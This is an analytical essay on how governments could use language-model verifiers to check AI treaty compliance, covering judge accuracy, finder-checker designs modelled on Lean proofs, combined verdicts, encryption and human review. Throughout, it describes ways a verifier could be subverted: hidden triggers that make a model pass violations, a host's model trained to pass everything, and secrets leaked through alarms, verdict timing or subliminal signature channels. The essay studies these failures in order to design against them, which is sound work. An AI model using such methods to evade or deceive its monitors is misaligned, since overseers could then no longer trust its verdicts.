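Special training can close much of the gap between small and large models. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, ran tests on about 19,500 short programs to find out which were correct, and trained small models on the results. They then measured each model's agreement with tests on new programs, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

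| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 0.5 billion | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | About 80 billion (estimate) | 0.54 | Not trained |

The 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one that was probably more than 25 times its size, although the larger model had no special training. A smaller verifier would take less compute to run, but even the half-billion-parameter version is far too large for anyone to read.

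Larger and newer models miss fewer errors, but they can still raise too many false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed computer hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. They also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. At those rates, 1,000 honest records would produce between 20 and 590 false alarms, so even an inspector who fully trusted large models would have to choose carefully among them.

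The closest test to a treaty inspection is in Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), *AIReg-Bench*. Legal experts read 120 invented descriptions of AI systems and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to comply with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Ten language models did the same. The researchers then measured how well each model agreed with the median expert, on a scale where 1 is perfect and near misses count for something:

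| Developer | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.86 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.73 |
| OpenAI | o3: 0.72 | o3 mini: 0.62 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 0.83 | Grok 3 mini: 0.73 |

The smaller model did worse in each pair. The o3 mini model was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the descriptions and stricter on only 2%. That bias would especially worry an inspector, because it favours a host who breaks the rules. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

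The experts agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.65 on a related scale. In one case, two gave the highest rating for compliance and the third gave the lowest. Two rival governments would probably disagree more often than lawyers working on the same project. When they did, no verifier could give an answer both would accept as correct.

Butler and colleagues also tried a compromise in which a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it contains sports terms, and a simple weighted sum of the answers gives the verdict. This method scored 81% on news topics, 41% on emotions and 69% on credit risk. On the last two, it scored higher than the language model did when answering directly.

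A treaty verifier could use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code updates a model's weights or reads from a restricted dataset. Ten such questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the two sides could agree in advance on the verdict for each set. But a language model would still supply the answers, and a hidden trigger could make all ten false.

### Writing rules that suit a simple verifier

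If no readable verifier can answer a question, the two sides can agree to ask one that a readable verifier can answer. Parties to nuclear treaties have done this for decades. Under New START, inspectors used simple radiation measurements to confirm that a warhead was absent, rather than trying to recognize one. This requires only counting neutrons and comparing the count with a threshold. Padilla and colleagues note that the simplest method for a given task is also the most likely to survive negotiations.

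A treaty could also exclude the cases that are hardest for a verifier. The Sandia classifier's main problem was uranium just below 90% enrichment. The two sides could agree that the host will present only items enriched above 90% or below 20%. That should make classification much easier, but the agreement would then need another way to handle items between 20% and 90%.

For AI, the most obvious simple rule is a limit on computation. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would be more intrusive and require more precise measurements. Much of what governments worry about could happen below that level. A developer could train a small model for a narrow military purpose, or make limited use of an existing powerful model. Even in a large project, Baker and colleagues think inspectors might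 be able to check a rule that covers 90% of the training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. If the training data contained 10 trillion word-pieces, the remaining 10% would be a trillion, which could include a lot of forbidden material.

Another option is to list the training programs the host may run instead of the methods it may not use. Reviewers from both sides would approve each program in advance, and the verifier would check only that the host was running an approved file with settings in an agreed range. The verifier could then check compliance with a ban on some training method by comparing hashes and a few numbers.

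This moves the difficult judgement to the approval stage, where people have more time. But the host would have to show its code to the reviewers, and that code may be one of the secrets the barrier is supposed to protect. Every new idea would also need approval, including harmless ones. That might suit governments that want to stop most AI research, but it would be a serious burden for those that want to ban only a few dangerous kinds.

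Baker and colleagues also warn that how to choose technical rules that achieve a policy goal is still unsolved. A limit on computation may be easy to check but fail to prevent the danger that led to the treaty, especially if developers learn to build the same capabilities with less computation. A broader rule could address the danger directly, but checking it would probably require a neural verifier.

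## Using a large model without having to trust it

Nobody can yet authenticate a verifier large enough to judge what an experiment is for or how useful a text would be to an attacker. But the two sides could use such a model if they didn't let it make the final decision alone. They could have a simple program check its findings, for example, or make the decision depend on a rival's model as well.

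### A finder and a checker

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Working out by hand that 8,051 is not prime takes a while, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can check this with one multiplication. They don't need to know who found the factors or whether that person is honest.

An inspection could divide the work in the same way. The finder, a large model, searches the host's records and points to evidence of a violation. The checker, a short program that both sides have read, tests that evidence and controls the only output.

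| Rule | What the finder supplies | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| No training on listed documents | A passage in the training data and the document it copies | Counts how many words match in the same order |
| No banned training method | A piece of the host's code and the banned function it imitates | Runs both on the same 1,000 inputs and compares the outputs |
| No model that can break into a certain type of computer | A prompt | Runs the code that the model writes in reply and looks for a hidden file from a test computer |

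A large model would still detect a forbidden document with small changes, which a hash comparison would miss. The checker would then only have to compare two texts.

This arrangement helps with certification. A hostile inspector might train the finder to leak secrets through false alarms, but the finder can only cite passages that are in the records. If the host has followed the rules and the checker works correctly, the output is always "no violation confirmed", and the inspector learns nothing else from it.

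### What mathematicians have learned from Lean

Mathematicians already accept results without having to trust whoever found them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement and then a proof, which Lean breaks down into elementary steps. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a small trusted checker also checks the output of an untrusted search.

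The search for a proof can be enormous. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released many new mathematical results, with Lean versions of a large share of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the proof had a Lean certificate, which the kernel could check, although apparently no human had understood the proof yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction at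 the centre of the proof as "some alien craziness".

A mathematician who relies on such a proof must trust the kernel instead of the model. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a forum for Lean users, Floris van Doorn guessed that the kernel has about 20,000 lines of code. That is far fewer than the 13 million lines of proof, but about ten times the number of instructions in the IBX II's program. A checker that only compares two texts could be far shorter.

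Even a small checker can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that he would not fix this by restricting what the search program can write, because an attacker could bypass that program. The kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself. A treaty checker would likewise have to withstand a finder that a hostile state had built to exploit the checker's bugs.

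Lean now comes with five kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one that Claude wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler could still introduce errors, so there is also a version in a different programming language. Disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026).

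People also have to read the statement whose proof the kernel has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a whole number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the error is easy to miss. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

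The proof in Lean may also differ from the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof does not depend on the written one, and it does not show that the written one is correct. Similarly, in an inspection, the checker would confirm only that two passages match, not any explanation that the finder wrote to go with them.

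Checking can also require a powerful computer. The Xena post reports that checking Anthropic's proof used up the available memory and required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Two governments would want evidence short enough to check on a computer they could authenticate.

### When the finder reports nothing

If the finder reports nothing, the checker has nothing to test. The output is the same whether the records are clean, the model missed a violation, or a hidden trigger kept it from reporting one.

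Mathematicians can prove that something does not exist because their statements are exact. It is likewise possible to prove that no record breaks an exact rule, such as a ban on files with certain hashes. But a short program can check every record against such a rule, so the two sides don't need a large model. A rule against helping with cyberattacks has no exact definition of a violation, so no one can prove that the records contain none.

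The arrangement therefore authenticates alarms but not passes, so it does not protect against a false pass. It helps an inspector who has caught a violation, because the host cannot easily dismiss the evidence.

The inspector can reduce this weakness by searching the same records again in a few years with a better model, if the host keeps the records and the inspector keeps their hashes. A host that cheats today would risk being caught by a future model, although the discovery might come too late to matter.

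### Two models and one verdict

Since nobody has to trust the finder, the inspector can bring one that the host could not have tampered with. If a checker can test the evidence, this works well for both sides, because the checker stops the inspector's model from raising false alarms.

For violations that no short program can confirm, each side could bring its own model and the device could combine their verdicts. There are four possible combinations and two obvious rules:

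| Host's model | Inspector's model | Either model can raise an alarm | Both models must agree on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| Alarm | Pass | Alarm | Pass |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

An inspector would have to insist that either model can raise an alarm on its own, so that the host's model cannot hide cheating that the inspector's model detects. If an alarm required both models to agree, the host could train its own model to pass everything, and no alarm would ever be raised.

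The choice also affects honest mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent records, and their mistakes are independent:

| Situation | Violations missed | Innocent records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either model can raise an alarm, both honest | 1% | 4% |
| Both must agree, both honest | 19% | 0.04% |
| Either can raise an alarm, host's model always passes | 10% | 2% |
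| Both must agree, host's model always passes | 100% | 0% |

When the host cheats, the inspector can do no better than it would with its own model alone, so the host's model adds nothing to authentication. The host's model is mainly useful to the host, which can see which alarms contradict its model's results and ask for a review.

The inspector also has to decide whether to show the host its model. A host with a copy could keep rewriting a forbidden record until the model passed it. But if the inspector keeps the model secret, the host cannot rerun it on its own computers to check that the verdicts are genuine. The host therefore needs a limit on how much the verdicts can reveal, whatever the model does.

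### How much verdicts can reveal

A pass-or-alarm verdict carries at most one bit, so 1,000 verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. A model with a billion one-byte parameters is eight million times that size, so an inspector could not steal it through the verdicts. But 125 bytes can hold three 256-bit encryption keys, so the host has good reason to keep keys and passwords out of the records.

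A Cold War plan shows what else would fit. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recounts that in 1978 the United States considered a system to show the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held missiles, without revealing which ones. A full list of the occupied silos would take 1,000 bits, one per silo.

The system needed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, so that the Americans could not forge the reports. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviets would have built the part that produced the checksums for the reports. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, realized that the signatures could carry hidden messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the simplest version:

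1. The sender has two secret keys that encrypt the same report differently.
2. Both encrypted versions turn back into the same report when the host decrypts them, so the host sees nothing wrong.
3. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1.
4. The receiver knows both keys and can tell which one the sender used.

Simmons wrote that by 1998 popular signature methods could conceal a couple of hundred bits. At 200 hidden bits per signature, the signatures on 1,000 verdicts could carry 25,000 bytes, compared with 125 bytes for the verdicts themselves at one bit each. The limit of one bit per verdict therefore holds only if the sender cannot vary anything else in the message. Some signature methods avoid this problem by allowing only one valid signature for each message.

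The timing of a verdict can also carry information. If the model could release each verdict at any of 256 moments, its timing could carry eight more bits, so the device should release verdicts on a fixed schedule.

The two sides can lower the limit further by releasing less:

| What the inspector learns about 1,000 records | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Every verdict | 1,000 bits |
| Every verdict, with no more than 20 alarms | 138 bits |
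| Only the number of alarms | 10 bits |
| Only whether there was an alarm | 1 bit |

For the second row, the device could withhold the whole batch and start an investigation if there were more than 20 alarms. The last two rows protect the host best, but the inspector would not know which records to follow up.

These limits help with certification because they hold no matter what the inspector's model does, as long as the host has closed every other channel. But at 1,000 verdicts a day, the verdicts could reveal about 46,000 bytes in a year, so an agreement would need to limit the number of verdicts as well as their size.

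### Comparing warheads under encryption

A 2023 scheme instead protects the host's data by having a neural network compare warheads using measurements that stay encrypted. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer.

A toy version works for addition. The host disguises 5 and 7 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 31, which gives 45 and 38. Someone who knows neither secret adds these to get 83. The host subtracts 71, the sum of the secrets, and gets 12. Real methods can also handle the other operations in a neural network, but they add a little random noise to every encrypted number. The noise grows with each operation, and removing it takes a lot of computation.

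The network is Siamese, meaning it has two identical branches with the same weights. One branch receives measurements of a trusted warhead and the other those of the inspected item. Each branch reduces its measurements to a short list of numbers, and a final step compares the two lists and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. This is a template method that uses a learned function in place of the agreed formula.

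A beam of gamma rays causes each isotope in the item to emit gamma rays at its own energies, which detectors measure. In the full design, each of eight detectors records 750 energy ranges at 900 points, producing 5.4 million numbers per item. The researchers simulated all of these measurements. Without encryption, the network was right 93.8% of the time on simulated warheads and fakes.

The encryption software could only handle values of up to seven bits, so the encrypted version had to be much smaller. It used 750 numbers from one point and one detector. Judging by the description of its layers, it has about 1,300 parameters.

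| Small network | Accuracy | Fakes accepted | Real warheads rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without encryption | 100% | None | None |
| With encryption | 93.4% | None | 22.5% |

The test set had only 34 comparisons, which the researchers ran 16 times in encrypted form because the noise can change the answer. The network accepted no fakes, which is encouraging, but at the false-alarm rate in the test, 980 real warheads would cause about 220 false alarms. The encrypted calculations took about 350 hours on a single processor thread, and a verifier with a billion parameters would be more than 700,000 times larger than the network tested. The researchers expected special hardware to make the method several orders of magnitude faster.

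The encryption helps with certification, because whoever runs the network cannot read the measurements, but it does not authenticate the network. A hidden trigger could still work on encrypted measurements, and the inspector would still have to trust the equipment that took them.

The scheme also keeps the network secret, which makes authentication even harder. An independent authority would own and run the network, while the host and the inspector could only submit a limited number of test measurements. The researchers recommend this because a host that could study the weights might construct measurements that fool the network, though they doubt that most such measurements would correspond to a real object. The inspector could not study the weights either, and would have to trust the authority.

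Encryption might help with authentication if the inspector supplied the network. The inspector could run it at home on encrypted records, without trusting the host's chips or showing the host the weights. But the verdict would also be encrypted, and the host could lie about it if it decrypted it alone, so the two sides would need a way to decrypt it together.

### People who review the alarms

Whichever arrangement the two sides choose, some alarms will be false, and a government will want to know which before it accuses a rival. To check, people could read the records inside the host's facility, without phones or notes. The inspector's staff would have no reason to cover up a violation, but they could later reveal what they remembered from the records. Using the host's staff would avoid that leak, but they could call every alarm false.

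False alarms could be a heavy burden on the host. If the device checks 1,000 records a day and wrongly flags 2% of them, the reviewers have to read 20 innocent records a day, or 7,300 a year. The host could reveal less by showing only the lines that triggered an alarm. The recording device would hash each line separately, adding random data so that nobody could guess the hidden lines from their hashes. The inspector could then confirm that the visible lines belong to the original record, but couldn't see whether the hidden lines contain an innocent explanation or a worse violation.

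The two sides could also agree on what the reviewers may tell their governments. A short list might be enough:

- The alarm was false.
- The reviewers confirmed a violation.
- The reviewers could not agree.

Each official report would be one of three statements, which carries about 1.6 bits, so the reports on 20 alarms would reveal at most 32 bits. The reviewers could identify a disputed record by its hash, which the inspector already has, so both governments would know which record was in dispute.

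But the limit applies only to the official reports. A reviewer could memorize a 256-bit key (64 hexadecimal characters) and write it down at home. The host would have to rely on reviewers being chosen carefully and on the inspector wanting to preserve the agreement. Human review of alarms therefore reduces false accusations but makes certification harder.

Reviewers may often disagree, as legal experts did when they rated AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The two governments would need a way to settle disagreements that always ends in a decision, perhaps a panel from a country that both accept. Otherwise the host could blame every alarm on a malfunction, and the inspector could claim cheating whenever the system failed.

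Reviewing alarms does not catch false passes, because those records never reach a person. The reviewers could also read a random sample of the records that passed. A hidden trigger would not help the host here, since people would judge the records without relying on the model. If 1% of the passed records broke the rules, reviewers who read 20 a day would have a 95% chance of finding a violation within 15 days, provided they recognized it.

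This check helps with authentication, but it exposes another 7,300 records a year and is poor at catching rare violations. If one in 10,000 passed records broke the rules, a year of reviews would have about a 52% chance of finding a violation.
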